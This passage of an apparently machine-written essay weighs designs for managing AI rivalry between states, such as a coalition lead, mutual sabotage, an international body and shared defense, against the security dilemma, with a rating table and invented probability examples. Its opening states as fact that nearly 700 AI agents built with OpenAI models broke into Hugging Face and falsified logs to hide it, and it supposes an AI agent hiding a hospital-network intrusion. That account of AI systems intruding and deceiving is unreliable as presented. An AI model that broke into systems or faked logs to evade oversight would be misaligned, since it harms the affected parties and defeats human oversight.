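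His point matters because once two countries have a channel for warnings, silence can look like a sign of a deliberate attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this was deliberate. It expects Washington to send a warning 80 percent of the time after an accident and 20 percent of the time after a deliberate attack. A warning then lowers Beijing's estimate to about 10 percent, but silence raises it to 63 percent. Yet Washington might be silent only because it doesn't know about the break-in, which the agent may have tried to hide. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they falsified logs to try to hide it.

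The dialogue shows that the two rivals can discuss AI while they fight over chips, but it gives little reason to think that either would admit inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA quotes, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. A body with real enforcement powers would also bring the dangers of disarmament and tyranny.

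### Shared defense

Countries can also make catastrophes harder to cause and easier to survive without giving anyone authority over the others. A country does not need permission to clean the air in its buildings, stockpile protective equipment or repair its software, and if its neighbor does the same, both are safer.

The AGI Rideout strategy applies a similar idea to the United States. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The country would prepare by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and finding ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. These measures would help avoid a strategic disaster and leave later leaders with as many options as possible.

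Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he also calls for better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and preparation across society for cyberattacks and other disasters. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single breakthrough would give anyone mastery. If he is wrong, and one country's AI starts improving itself very quickly, strong defenses against ordinary attacks may not help its rivals much.

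Parts of both strategies could also alarm other countries. Tools for countering a rival's weapons may also be useful for attacking that rival. And if both countries invest enough to be sure they don't fall behind, they are following much the same rule as A and B in the three-round example.

Sharing also has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and against old infrastructure, where operators may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they can't shut the system down or the software's maker has gone out of business. They would spread technologies that favor defense and restrict those that favor attack and could cause a catastrophe. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which technologies to restrict, and countries denied them may suspect that safety is a pretext.

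### Rating the designs

A high rating in the first five rows means the design would worsen the security dilemma. The ratings are rough judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because a single severe problem can start a war.

| | Lasting lead | Mutual sabotage | Common body | Shared defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage to attack | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Difficulty of telling defense from attack | High | High | Medium | Low to medium |
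| Dependence on good intentions | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Size and speed of the power shift | High | Low while it works | Medium | Low |
| Threat to mutual vulnerability | High | Medium | Low until members disarm | Low |
| Parties that must comply | Few at first, then all | Two or three | Nearly all | One can start alone |

**Advantage to attack.** A coalition that can stop misuse anywhere can also attack anywhere. Building only tools that work on its own territory would lower its rating but leave it unable to police anyone else. Mutual sabotage works only while data centers are easy to attack, so dispersing them would lower the rating and weaken the deterrent. A common body can ban weapons that favor attack, but its records would help anyone choosing targets, and a large enforcement service would raise its rating. Shared defenses make attacks harder, though the rating would rise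 if new diseases kept outpacing vaccines.

**Difficulty of telling defense from attack.** A coalition's reserve of superior AI gets the worst rating, but joint control by several comparable powers would improve it. Code that a state plants in a rival's data center to deter a bid for dominance could also prepare the way for an invasion. Limits on targets would help only if both sides could check them. Outsiders can follow a common body's votes and budget more easily than its use of data, so inspectors that report only a verdict would improve its rating. Air filters threaten nobody, but tools that find software flaws can help attackers. Publishing fixes promptly would reduce that worry.

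**Dependence on good intentions.** Everyone outside a leading coalition would depend on the good intentions of its present and future leaders. Limits built into the coalition's AI could reduce this dependence if outsiders could verify them. Sabotage requires less goodwill, but each government must resist using it merely to help its own companies. Reliable inspections would make such abuse easier to spot. Officials of a common body could misuse their powers, so dividing command among rival blocs would lower this design's dependence rating. With shared defense, a country that neglects its own preparations mostly harms itself, but the rating for shared defense would rise if one government controlled the only vaccine factories.

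A lasting lead could shift a lot of power very quickly if AI began to improve itself, though sharing each gain promptly would make the shift smaller. Sabotage keeps rivals close in power until a secret project succeeds, and then the shift could be just as sudden. A common body might eventually hold more force than any member, but the members can slow the transfer. Shared defense changes relative power only a little unless some countries are much better protected than others.

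A decisive lead might let a coalition disarm its nuclear rivals and so end mutual vulnerability, though Fearon doubts it. The threat would be smaller if the coalition gave up ocean sensor networks and large missile defenses. Mutual sabotage leaves nuclear arsenals alone and may prevent the development of AI that could threaten them. But a cyberattack on a power grid could accidentally disable nuclear command systems, so an agreement to avoid shared networks would help. A common body would have little effect on mutual vulnerability until its members handed over their nuclear weapons, when the effect would become large. Shared defense would threaten mutual vulnerability only if a country reserved shelters or missile defenses for its own people.

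The number of parties matters because each one can defect. A leading coalition needs only its own members at first, but it can keep its lead only if everyone else accepts it or lacks the means to catch up. Keeping the lead would be harder if more countries made chips. Mutual sabotage mainly involves the United States and China, though Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If smaller states could build dangerous systems, they would have to be part of the standoff. A common body needs nearly every country unless a few suppliers can control all the advanced chips. A single country can start shared defense, but stopping a pandemic early would require many to join.

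### Whether such projects are especially prone to the dilemma

We can say that projects to secure civilization are "especially" prone to the security dilemma only if we compare them with something else. Suppose an ordinary government buys 500 tanks to guard its border.

Once the tanks have made the border safe, the finance ministry will object to buying more, but a project to prevent extinction has no obvious stopping point. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives on average, even without counting future generations. Officials who reason this way will see 100 deaths in a raid on a foreign laboratory as a small loss by comparison. Foreign governments can do the same calculation and see how easily someone could justify a raid on them.

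Tanks also stay in their own country in peacetime, while a monitoring system operates inside other countries every day. Tanks frighten only the countries they can reach, and those countries can look for allies elsewhere, but a government frightened by a worldwide project may have no potential allies outside it. Rivals can also match a tank force within a few years, whereas a decisive AI lead or a world authority might be permanent.

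Tanks protect only their owner and its allies, but a project that stops an engineered virus also helps outsiders, because the virus threatens everyone. Defenses against a virus are also easier to share than tanks, because a government that gives away a vaccine formula still has the formula and faces fewer infections from abroad. AI inspectors might make agreements easier to check, although Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

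An outside government can weigh a project's danger against its benefit. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of subjugation by the coalition outweighed the added safety and left the government 3.5 percentage points worse off per decade. A neighbor's tanks that bring a 0.3 percent chance of conquest and no benefit would leave it only 0.3 points worse off. Shared defenses that cut the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent and add a 0.1 percent chance of subjugation would leave it 0.9 points better off. With these invented figures, the coalition's project is more than ten times as threatening as the tanks, while the shared defenses are good for everyone.

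A project to protect civilization is therefore not always more dangerous than an ordinary arms program. Its founders can often avoid means that are intrusive, worldwide or permanent. But the goal makes the stakes unlimited, so it is hard to stop expanding the project. Founders might start with vaccines, add inspectors after a near miss, and then want a force to back up the inspectors, because each step would look small compared with extinction. In this respect such projects are especially prone to the security dilemma, even when they begin harmlessly. Founders could reduce the danger by committing, while they still need outside governments' help, to get those governments' approval for each new power.
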